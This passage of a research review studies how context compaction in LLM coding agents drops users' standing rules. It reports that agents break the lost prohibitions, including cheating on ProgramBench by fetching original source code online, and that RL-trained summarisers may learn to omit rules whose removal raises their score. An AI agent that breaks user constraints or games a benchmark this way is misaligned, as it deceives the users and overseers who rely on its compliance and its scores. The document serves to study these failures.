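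Models that obey the surviving rules perfectly may not do so in longer sessions, because models follow even visible prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows. Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports a worst case in which Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn, 33% at the sixteenth and 20% at the twenty-fifth. The model never stopped following instructions to include something, such as a status line. Each reply with a status line serves as an example for the next one, whereas obeying a prohibition adds no visible example to the conversation.

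Chen tested the effect of length with an uncompressed history of only about 5,900 tokens, while Anthropic's automatic compaction starts at 50,000 tokens or more. A prohibition could therefore lose much of its influence on a deployed agent before anything removes it.

### Which component decides

In most of these runs, the same model wrote the summary and then acted on it. To separate the two roles, Chen took three models whose own summaries had led to high, intermediate and low violation rates, and tested every combination of them as summariser and agent. The violation rate depended on which model wrote the summary rather than which model acted on it. Obeying every rule it sees does not help an agent follow a rule that the summary omits.

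The acting model still affects retention somewhat. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues gave three models the same summaries, 18.5% of which contained the user's standing instruction. Effective retention was 13% for Gemma 4 E4B, 24% for gpt-oss-120b and 28% for Qwen3-30B. All three complied more than 98% of the time when the instruction came after the summary, so the summaries were limiting retention in all three.

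*CompAct-Bench* varied the summariser instead, with summaries limited to 10% of the original length. The acting model had reliably solved all the tasks before compaction, but afterwards its success rate ranged from 46.0% to 68.5%, depending on which model wrote the summary. These figures measure task completion, and an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule.

The model that loses a fact and the model that makes the resulting mistake can also be separate parts of one system. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, simulated a bank's checks on its customers. In some versions, one component gathered the facts and another decided the case from a written handoff. All the components worked from the same policy manual. The table gives the share of policy-relevant facts that disappeared when they had to pass through two handoffs:

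| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no handoffs | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Three-stage pipeline | 9 of 16 | 1 of 30 |
| Coordinator with subagents | 22 of 26 | 1 of 18 |

In one pair of cases, omitting a fact from the handoff led to opposite errors. When the handoff left out a hidden owner of the customer's business, the deciding component failed to escalate the case. When it left out a mismatch in birth date and nationality, which showed that the customer was not the politician of the same name, the component escalated needlessly. Li and Wang counted a fact as lost when certain marker words appeared in none of the handoffs, so some facts counted as lost may have been paraphrased. The agents also handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly in every respect, so the counts are a weak guide to how a competent system would behave.

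Chen's results show that the loss depends on the program around the summarising model as well as on the model itself. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in the main test, but broke it in 70% of 20 runs when LangMem, a widely available memory library, managed the compaction. With the same library, DeepSeek-V4's violation rate was 95%. The surrounding program sets the summarising prompt and the space available, and changing it can affect the outcome as much as changing the model.

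Methods that ignore content had both the worst and the best results. Keeping only the most recent turns led to violations in 38% of runs. Also keeping the oldest turn reduced violations to zero, because that turn contained the rule.

### Less room, fewer rules

Chen also varied the word limit, which gives an empirical version of a rate-distortion curve. The rate is the number of words allowed, and the distortion is the share of runs with a violation. At 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and 7% of the runs ended in a violation. At 15 words, 23% of the rules survived and 28% of the runs ended in a violation.

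The curve describes what these summarisers achieved, which may be far worse than the best possible trade-off. Violations generally rose as the limit shrank, but at some steps they fell. A true rate-distortion function can't have such reversals, because an optimal compressor can leave extra room unused.

A rule in these tests takes about 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words. It would fit into 300 words but can't fit into 15 without rewording, so the 15-word limit forced some of the loss. That limit is also far shorter than the summaries written with no word limit in Wang and colleagues' tests, which averaged between about 300 and 860 tokens. Chen's 300-word limit falls within that range, so the 12% of rules lost at that length is more informative about ordinary use.

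*What to Keep, What to Forget* derives a lower limit on errors from the amount of space available. Let Q be a later question, Y its answer, M the number of possible answers and B the number of bits that the compressed text can hold. Then

P(error) ≥ [H(Y | Q) − B − 1] / log₂ M

If there are 1,024 equally likely answers and the text holds 4 bits, the error rate must be at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50%. But the question of whether an agent may take a given action has only two answers, so H(Y | Q) is at most 1 and the formula gives no minimum above zero. For a single known question, a lack of space need not cause any violations.

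The summary is written without knowledge of which question will come up. The survey estimates that this requires H(Q) extra bits, where H(Q) is the uncertainty about the question. That estimate seems much too low. For 100 equally likely yes-or-no questions with unrelated answers, H(Q) is about 6.6 bits, but a text that can answer any one of them without error has to hold 100 bits.

A second set of measurements shows a similar decline on real material. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, compressed 20 files of instructions that developers had written for coding agents. The request told the models to keep every safety rule and every command word for word. The shares that survived were:

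| Length kept | Safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Procedures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety rules, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 83% | 48% |
| 25% | 39% | 65% | 29% |
| 10% | 24% | 54% | 16% |

The comparison doesn't establish that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives procedures priority over safety rules, although the model appears to. On a larger set of 50 files, keeping only the first half of each file preserved 50% of the safety rules and 82% of the procedures, so almost the same gap appears when no model chooses what to keep. The gap may come from where developers put their rules or from the test for survival, which looks for key words. The researchers also truncated any summary that exceeded the limit before scoring it, so a rule near the end could be lost even though the model had kept it.

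Repeated compaction adds to the loss. In Chen's tests, violations rose to 78% after four rounds. Zerhoudi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to halve the text's length five times, and the share of safety rules that survived fell from 53% after the first round to 10% after the fifth. Only about 4% would have been left if every rule had a 53% chance of surviving each round, so some rules are evidently more durable than others.

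### What the acting model already knows

Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the general norms. Chen attributes the difference to training, which has taught models to refuse certain actions whether or not their instructions mention them. In compression terms, the norm is decoder side information, meaning information the decoder has without receiving it in the compressed text.

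Even if summaries kept general norms more often than company rules, most of the difference in violations must come from how the acting models behave without the rule. If each task had the same number of runs, 105 runs involved company rules, with about 52 violations, and 84 involved general norms, with about 5. At most 105 of the roughly 150 lost rules were company rules, so at least 45 were general norms. The agents therefore broke a missing general norm at most 11% of the time (5 of 45) and a missing company rule at least 50% of the time (52 of 105).

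Side information makes a violation less likely but no less harmful. Someone who considers breaking a general norm five times as harmful as breaking a company rule might therefore lose as much when a summary omits the norm as when it omits the rule. Omitting a norm is also safer only if the acting model learned it in training. If the summariser is a different model and omits a norm because it would follow the norm itself, the acting model may not do the same.

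A summariser that used this side information correctly would drop the general norms first and save its space for the company rules. Peyrard's theory of summarisation leads to the same choice. It measures a summary's informativeness by summing −log P_K(ω) over the units of meaning ω in the summary, weighted by each unit's prominence, where P_K is high for things the reader already knows. If a reader gives a general norm a probability of 1/2 and a company's spending limit a probability of 1/1,000, and the two are equally prominent, the norm contributes 1 bit and the limit about 10.

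The summaries in Chen's tests did not follow this principle. About 39 of the 189 kept the rule. Even if all 39 concerned company rules, the other 66 of the 105 company rules (63%) were lost. Tight word limits may have forced some of these omissions, but the word-limit experiment also raises doubts about which rules were dropped first. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of lost rules rose more than sixfold, from 12% to 77%, while violations only quadrupled. If every violation followed an omission, more than half of the omissions at 300 words led to a violation, compared with 36% at 15 words. One possible explanation is that the summaries drop company rules first and drop the better-protected norms only when space is very short, which is the wrong order. The tests are too small to settle this.

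Summaries of real coding sessions show the wrong order more directly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, they lost about 36% of the instructions on how to work and what to leave alone, but only 6.2% of the feature requirements, which an agent can often work out from its own code.

The evidence for a difference between company rules and general norms comes from nine tasks written by one author, each run only a few times. The difference is in the same direction as Wang and colleagues' finding that agents usually complied with lost instructions from real software projects, and many of those instructions may have asked for ordinary good practice. The results apply only to rules that compaction can remove. Some agent programs always keep the developer's system prompt, so a company rule placed there would survive.

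### Moving a rule into the weights

Developers can deliberately turn an instruction into side information. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes context distillation, which trains a model to assign the same probabilities to text without a prompt as it would with that prompt. One purpose was to free the space the prompt takes up in the context window.

Context distillation trains a model to reproduce the effect that a prompt has on later text, which training on the text of the prompt would not do. For example, a model that reads the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Training on that list teaches a model something about counting, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new conversation.

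In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student model generates responses without the prompt. A teacher model that has the prompt in its context gives a probability for each token, and training reduces the divergence between the two models' predictions. The student is therefore trained on the kind of text it will produce when the prompt is missing. An agent is in the same situation when a summary has dropped a rule.

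Training could suit a company policy that rarely changes, although the company would need its own version of the model and would have to train it further whenever the policy changed. Training is of little use for an instruction such as "don't act until I tell you to", which a user gives during a session and may withdraw an hour later.

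## Coding agents that keep the goal and lose the rules

A coding agent can work on one task for hours and compact its history many times. Its files preserve most of what it has built, but the rules for the job may exist only in the opening message. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how well agents finished long tasks after compaction and how many of the rules their summaries kept.

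### Long tasks and five ways to compact

All the agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source program for coding agents, so differences between programs could not affect the comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compacted its context too rarely to be informative.

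The agents worked on tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do better on a test. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), it gets a program that it can run but not read, plus the documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way.

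Salle and colleagues compared five compaction methods:

| Method | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Self-summarisation | A summary by its own model |
| Tool-output pruning | Its history without old tool results, and a summary once the history is still too long |
| Filesystem offloading | A summary, plus a file containing the full history |
| Reasoning removal | A summary by a model that could not see the agent's older reasoning |
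| Small-model summary | A summary by Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model |

They also varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed, and neither did Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive on PaperBench, where it scored 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards, but its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion for any model.

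No method beat ordinary self-summarisation, and some did worse. When Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Offloading, which discards nothing, didn't help either, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24. These comparisons use a few tasks with two runs per setting and leave out runs that produced no valid submission, so they could miss a modest effect.

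### Three rules and thirty summaries

ProgramBench's opening message contains three rules. The agent must not copy the original program's source or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation rather than a wrapper around the existing one. After compaction, the agent has these rules only if the summary restates them. OpenCode prompts the summariser for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

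Despite that request, the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, although few runs lasted that long. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each rule was present, and a person who labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts mostly agreed. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, only the model counted the rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

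The three models differed greatly:

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

These differences account for only part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65. The GPT models generally compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so they wrote most of the later summaries, and the pooled average would have risen even if no model's summaries had got worse. But if each model had lost rules at a constant rate, an average of 0.92 at the first compaction would mean that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at least two thirds of the first summaries, which is unlikely unless it also did most of the runs.

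### Summaries of summaries

At the tenth compaction, the summariser reads the ninth summary and whatever the agent has done since, not the original conversation. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Compaction Theory* that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and other agents all work this way, because rereading the full history each time would be slow and expensive. They estimate that summarising an 800,000-token session in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

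*ConCise* (2026) describes the consequence with a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. If Z is a fact from early in the session and Sₙ is the nth summary, then

I(Z; Sₙ₊₁) ≤ I(Z; Sₙ)

as long as nothing supplies the fact again. A later summary can't contain more information about an early rule than the summary it was made from. The inequality makes losses permanent, but it doesn't require them to grow, because a summariser could copy the same sentence forward every time.

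In practice, losses grow with repeated compaction. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 unusual project rules, such as never using the Redis database for caching, into an 88-turn conversation. Of these rules, 91% survived one compaction, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. The text also shrank each time, to a ninth of its original length, then a seventeenth, then a thirty-first, so the losses reflect both repetition and lack of space.

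*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated the two using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Chains of eight agents played the games, one life each. Each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters, enough to state all the rules of a game. In the ordinary chain, each agent had seen only the previous note and its own life when it wrote its note. In another version, it could also read the full record of every earlier life, but its note had the same length limit.

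The agents in the ordinary chain learned less than a single agent that played all eight lives and kept its whole history. In the games with the largest losses, letting the writer read the full record recovered 70–82% of the difference for the stronger models. Most of that loss therefore came from summarising summaries rather than from the 300-character limit. The share may be smaller for ProgramBench's rules, because a summariser can copy a stated rule without seeing the evidence behind it, whereas Liu's agents had to work out their rules from several lives.

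### Instructions in real sessions

Benchmarks give all their instructions at the start, while people add and change instructions as they work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers who had agreed to the logging. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work in about half of all turns.

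Salle and colleagues examined 44 of these sessions that included a compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, then judged whether the next summary conveyed each one. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for features to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what to do or touch.

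Of the 39 "how to work" instructions, 14 were lost, so the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. Of the 96 feature instructions, 6 were lost, which gives a range of about 3% to 13%. The gap is therefore clear, but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol, as a second judge, found more losses overall (24.5%) but the same contrast between features and the other two kinds of instruction.

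### What an agent needs in order to continue

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent has to know which program it is building, but it can keep working without knowing that it may not use the internet. On this account, the implicit distortion measure penalizes losing the goal much more than losing a rule.

Ordinary benchmark scores use a similar measure, since a program passes its tests whether or not the agent cheated. The researchers recalculated the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench scores, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agent had compacted. The recalculated scores fell from 0.03 below the average with no compactions to 0.28 below with 32 or more compactions. Long runs also give an agent more time to cheat, and each group contained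 only a few violations, so the results don't show that compaction caused the fall.

The other half of their explanation is that the agent's files remain on disk, so after a compaction it can open its own code and see what it has built so far. *What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts that errors will grow ever faster under repeated summarising if the lost material cannot be recovered, and stay flat if the agent can retrieve it. The flat task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are consistent with the agent retrieving what it lost.

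The agent's ability to recover requirements from its files explains why some losses do little harm, but not why the summaries favour features. The judge saw only the summary, so it counted any requirement missing from the summary as lost, even if the agent could have recovered it from its code.

Files also restore less than they seem to. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a session in which an agent running Qwen3.8-27B had chosen a fix for a copy-and-paste problem but had not started building it when compaction occurred. When they restarted the session from that point without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. With the standard summary from Pi, the program it was running in, it did so in 13 of 35. The summaries presented the agent's open investigation as a finding that the approach wouldn't work, and agents then treated this as their own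 conclusion.

Many of the agents reopened the relevant file, which was the same in every run. Those that had already recalled the plan kept to it 86% of the time, compared with 44% for those that had to work it out again from the code. Woolford and Suzuki's own method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, preserved the plan in 24 of 35 runs. Most of this evidence comes from one model, and all of it from one session.

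A missing rule is harder to recover than a missing plan, because an agent is unlikely to look for a rule if nothing in its context indicates that the rule existed. This may be partly why a saved copy of the whole history didn't help the agents in OpenCode.

### Position, wording and habit

The same pattern of losses could have other causes. Distance from the summarising prompt can't be the only one, because ProgramBench states its goal and its rules in the same opening message. The summariser could also be keeping what the history repeats. Everything the agent does after the opening message relates to the goal, while the rule against copying may not come up again until copying would help the agent.

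*Lost in Context Compaction* provides some evidence for this. Keeping only the last five turns retained at most 0.4% of the instructions planted in first messages, but 17.5% of the instructions from real software issues, because agents sometimes restated the latter as they worked.

Wording may matter too, because a feature request usually names something concrete to add, while a limit is often a prohibition. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* found that prohibitions lose force in long conversations even without compaction. Its tests included an easy prohibition and a hard requirement to rule out difficulty as the explanation. One of the four models it examined in detail, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules.

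A summariser may also be imitating examples from its training. When people hand over unfinished work, they tend to list what they have done and what comes next, and leave out rules that everyone on the project knows. OpenCode's prompt encourages a similar format, since five of the six items it lists cover progress, files, next steps and technical decisions, and only one covers the user's requests and constraints.

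None of these accounts explains why GPT-5.3-Codex lost over five times as many rules as Claude Opus 4.6 from the same opening messages with the same prompt. It may have learned to rely on different software. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI restores a session's initial context after a compaction, in the position the model was trained on. If that context includes the rules, the summary doesn't need to repeat them. OpenCode doesn't restore the rules, so any that the summary left out would be lost. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

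A matched pair of instructions could test the other explanations. "Do not edit the login page" limits what the agent may do, while "Do not show the login page" describes the product. Both are prohibitions of the same length, and an investigator could put either one at the same point in the same session, just before compaction, so that the agent had no time to act on it. If summaries still kept the second instruction more often, position, length, negative wording and repetition could not explain the difference.

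The investigator could then say that the next step involves the login page. This should make a summariser more likely to keep the ban on editing if it keeps what the next steps require, but should have little effect if it follows a habitual format.

### Whether lost rules led to cheating

Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a ProgramBench rule, 10 did so before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so compaction did not start most of the cheating. Yang and colleagues had already seen models ignore visible rules. When they gave agents internet access but forbade cheating, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are approximate.

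The appendix of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* shows that when the GPT models broke rules, they almost always started after the first compaction. This was true of 10 of GPT-5.4's 11 rule-breaking runs and all 10 of GPT-5.3-Codex's. In 15 of the 21 runs, the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the rule. The paper's main text doesn't distinguish between models and says that cheating began before the first compaction.

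That timing is weak evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, because these models' summaries usually lacked most of the rules. Salle and colleagues therefore looked at runs that had no violations before their first compaction. All the later violations in these runs involved the internet rule. About 79% of the summaries lacked that rule, and 23 of the 26 violations (88%) followed such a summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the real sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents broke 7 of the 24 that had been dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that had been preserved (19%). That difference could also be due to chance.

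Both results are compatible with a doubling of the risk and with no effect. Chen's experiment with company policies found a much clearer effect, but each of its tasks ended with a request that the agent could satisfy only by breaking the rule. Ordinary work may never include such a request, and half of the constraints that the real summaries dropped never came up again.

Cheating could also cause the loss of a rule, since an agent that is already cheating may leave the rule out of its summary. This doesn't explain the differences between models, because Claude Opus 4.6 cheated earliest and kept the most rules.

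### Why 81% survive here and 17% elsewhere

Wang and colleagues found that compressors kept an average of 17% of planted standing instructions. Summaries of real coding sessions kept 81% of constraints, but part of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were features to build, which Wang and colleagues would treat as part of the task. The real summaries kept about 64% of the instructions on how to work and what to leave alone, which are closer to Wang and colleagues' standing instructions.

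The choice of summariser could explain most of the remaining gap. Converted to the same scale, Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 83% of ProgramBench's rules in each summary, GPT-5.4 kept 41% and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. Changing only the model therefore makes a bigger difference than the gap between the two studies. The 17% average includes token deletion and the five-turn method, which kept almost nothing, along with several open-weight models, whereas the real sessions came from Claude Code.

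The planted tests also used severe compression, shrinking histories of 100,000 tokens by an average factor of 182. The factor was 9 in the first of Zahn and Chana's rounds, where 91% of the rules survived. The planted instructions came in the first message and nobody in the history had acted on them, whereas real users can state a constraint at any point and repeat it when the agent goes wrong. But planting is not the main problem, since the same compressors also lost most of the instructions from real software issues.

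The two studies also measured retention differently. Wang and colleagues knew which instruction they had planted. Salle and colleagues relied on a language model to find the constraints in each session, so any instruction it missed was not counted. If summarisers tend to miss the same sentences, the 81% figure is too high. It also covers only a single compaction, and the ProgramBench results suggest that fewer constraints would remain after ten.

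Running the same summarisers on both sets of histories would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the conversations. Neither group has reported this test.

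## Compressors trained on task reward

The summarisers described so far mostly learned to summarise in general training and were then prompted with what to keep. Some developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on compaction itself. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The reward implies a distortion measure, though here too nobody has to write one down.

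### How the reward reaches a summary

Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe the process for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Composer works on a programming task until its context reaches a fixed length. The program around it then inserts a request for a summary. Composer thinks about what to include, writes the summary, and continues from the summary and a record of its plan and remaining tasks. This cycle may repeat several times on a hard task. The final score for the run applies to every token Composer wrote, including the summaries.

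*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of the arithmetic. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, so each success has an advantage of 0.25 and the failure has −0.75. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed one less likely. A summary that caused the failure by omitting a file path becomes less likely, but so does a good summary in a run that failed for some other reason. Such errors average out only over many runs.

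Let J(m) be the average reward when the agent continues from summary m, and let m′ be the same summary without a certain item. The effective distortion of omitting the item is

d = J(m) − J(m′)

This measure averages over everything that might happen later, which makes it an amended measure of the kind used in indirect source coding. An untrained summariser has to estimate how often a detail will matter. Training replaces that estimate with how often the detail mattered in the training tasks.

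### What the systems reward

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. Other systems use simpler rewards. MemAgent reads a long document in chunks and rewrites a short memory after each one. In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents that search the web. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents, and they report that their method was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) left the models unchanged and improved the written instructions for the summariser.

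| System | What earns reward | Length limit | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Good code, with extra rewards for style and conduct | Summarises at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens | Half as much error from compaction as with a tuned prompt |
| MemAgent | A correct final answer | Memory of 1,024 tokens in a window of about 8,000 | 74% accuracy on 896,000 tokens, against 2% for the original 7B model |
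| ReSum | A correct final answer | Window of 32,000 tokens | 4.5 points from summaries, and more from training |
| CompactionRL | A correct solution | Window of 80,000 tokens, at most three summaries | From 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems |
| ACON | A completed task, minus a charge for context | Compresses histories above 4,096 tokens | From 43.5% to 56.5% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps |

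Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. For comparison, Cursor used a prompt that was thousands of tokens long, had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and produced more than 5,000 tokens of context. In one published example, Composer spent 170 turns getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor and reduced over 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary covers the goal, the code written so far, errors, remaining problems and file locations. It has no heading for the user's rules, although the request contained few rules.

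MemAgent's results show that information can survive hundreds of rewrites when the reward depends on it. The model reads in chunks of 5,000 tokens, so it rewrites its memory about 700 times over a document of 3.5 million tokens. The 7B model's accuracy fell only from 81% on documents of 7,000 tokens to 72% at that length. Even if lost facts caused the whole drop, each rewrite must have kept the necessary facts more than 99.9% of the time.

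Yu and colleagues also varied where the key facts appeared in the document, and average accuracy was about the same for the beginning, middle and end. Training therefore seems able to remove the position effect found in untrained summarisers. But MemAgent has an easier task than an agent's summariser, because the question is in its window throughout. Training also doesn't explain all of the gain over direct reading. The same procedure without training was more accurate than direct reading too, though its accuracy still dropped substantially on long documents.

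In ReSum, reinforcement learning trains the agent that reads the summaries and leaves the summariser unchanged. The summariser is a separate model that learned from more than 9,000 examples written by a larger model. In rate-distortion terms, this adapts the decoder to a fixed code. Wu and colleagues put the further gain from training at 8.2%, but averaged over their three agents and three benchmarks, the trained agents scored only 4.4 points higher than the untrained ones using the same summariser.

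Li and colleagues measured the effects of learning to write summaries and learning to work from them separately by repeating their training without updating the summary tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, this version of GLM-4.5-Air reached 64.5%, so learning to work from summaries accounted for 4.7 points of the gain and learning to write them for 1.9. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 0.4 and 4.5 points, respectively. The scores varied by about two points between evaluations, so neither split is exact.

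ACON learns from comparisons rather than from a single score. Kang and colleagues ran an agent on each task with and without compression and collected the tasks it completed only when the context was uncompressed. A language model compared the two contexts, described what the compressed one lacked, and rewrote the summarising instructions. This raised the score on AppWorld from 43.5% to 51.2%. A second pass identified the information the agent had used in successful runs and shortened the instructions' list of what to keep accordingly. The score rose to 56.5%, about the same as the 56.0% without compression. On a set of office tasks, though, the second pass lowered the score from 74.7% to 72.6%. The comparison may matter less than it seems, because feedback from the failed runs alone gave 50.6% on AppWorld after the first pass, one task fewer out of 168.

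### The price of a rule

Keeping a rule takes space. Suppose that each token in a summary must add 0.005 to the expected reward to justify its place. If a rule is n tokens long, matters in a share p of runs, and costs c in reward when the agent breaks it, it is worth keeping only if

p × c > 0.005 × n

A 15-token rule must therefore raise the expected reward by more than 0.075 to be worth keeping. If the rule matters in 5% of runs, breaking it must lower the reward by a amount c greater than 0.075/0.05 = 1.5. When success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a mistake can lower the reward by at most 1, so an optimal summariser would drop the rule even if breaking it always made the agent fail the task. If violations don't affect the reward, c is zero and the rule is never worth keeping.

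This calculation assumes that the agent breaks a rule if and only if the summary omits it. In the inbox experiment, the deletion rate was only 29 percentage points higher when the summary lacked the instruction. With that difference, the penalty for a violation would have to exceed 1.5/0.29, or about 5.2.

The price of 0.005 is invented, but such prices exist. In MemAgent, a rule can displace other information from a full memory, so its price is the reward that the displaced information would have earned. ACON's stated objective subtracts an explicit charge for context. Composer's reward includes a penalty for long runs,

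C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The cost of one more unit is the slope of this curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as the run gets longer. With q = ½, a unit costs half as much at kx = 3 as at the start. Cursor's list of what counts towards x does not mention summaries, so the penalty may not apply to them directly.

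Li and colleagues' reward does not penalise length, and their model's summaries grew longer during training. When they excluded the summary tokens from the updates, the summaries got shorter. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports the opposite extreme, a summariser trained only on a length penalty. Its summaries soon had a median length of 139 tokens, and accuracy fell sharply.

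When space is unlimited, training creates no incentive to remove or keep an unscored rule. Some unscored rules, however, make a high score harder to reach. ProgramBench counts passed tests, so an agent that has forgotten the ban on internet access could score higher by downloading the original source code. Omitting the ban then has *negative* distortion, and training on that score would favour the omission even with unlimited space. Training may also favour omitting an instruction to ask first if nobody is there to answer. Li and colleagues prompt the agent after each compaction to continue "without asking any further questions".

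ACON's comparisons have the same gap. If compression drops a rule and the agent completes the task by breaking it, the run counts as a success, so the omission never appears among the failures. The second pass could remove more rules, because a prohibition that the agent obeyed may look like information it never used.

Several of these methods reduce the danger by keeping some instructions outside the summary. ReSum always restores the user's question, and ACON leaves the task and the system prompt uncompressed. But this means the summariser isn't trained to preserve those instructions. It could learn to leave them out, and they would then be lost in a program that didn't restore them.

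### Evidence on retention after training

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many standing instructions a model's summaries keep before and after this kind of training. The closest evidence is in an appendix to *CompactionRL*, in which Claude Opus 5 scored summaries from 79 software tasks from 0 to 5 on five criteria. The largest improvement was in preserving the task's requirements, constraints and acceptance criteria, where summaries averaged 3.67 from a model trained without compaction and 4.00 from the model trained with it. The average gain across all five criteria was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42.

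The result is encouraging, but it combines rules with requirements for the code, and the tests that determine the reward check many of those requirements. A higher score is therefore expected if training preserves whatever the reward depends on. The summarising prompt also repeated the original task and asked for all the user's explicit requests, so the model did not have to find them in a long history. Cursor evaluates how well Composer follows prompts and rules, but its report gives no results for rules that the model had to preserve in a summary.

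Training may also stop well short of the optimum in the calculation. Suppose omitting a rule lowers an agent's success rate from 50% to 45%. An investigator would need about 1,600 runs with the rule and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Reinforcement learning updates contain the same noise, although they don't involve such a test. Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on about 11,000 runs in total, and any one kind of rule might matter in very few of them.

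A model may therefore keep the summarising habits it had before this training, whether good or bad. Some training methods, such as MemAgent's, encourage this by penalising departures from the original model's predictions, whereas *CompactionRL* sets that penalty to zero.

### Putting violations into the reward

Developers can change this calculation by penalizing violations. With a penalty of 2 for breaking the 15-token rule, keeping the rule in the compressed text would be worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, more than the 0.075 by which it reduces the reward. If the training tasks contained many different rules, the model might learn to keep rules in general, including ones it had never seen.

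Cursor already adjusts Composer's reward in this way for other behaviour. It penalises the model for leaving its own to-do items unfinished, and added further rewards after noticing unwanted habits, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a more precise method in the next version, which corrects a specific behaviour where it occurs instead of relying only on the final score. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) applies a similar idea to memory by combining success on later questions with a verifier's score for each update, so a bad update can lower the reward even if no later question exposes it.

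These approaches require someone to decide what counts as a violation or a bad update. *SUMONE* (2026) avoids this by hiding parts of the old history and rewarding summaries that help another model reconstruct them. This measure resembles log loss on the source, and neither accounts for how much harm omitting a rule would do.

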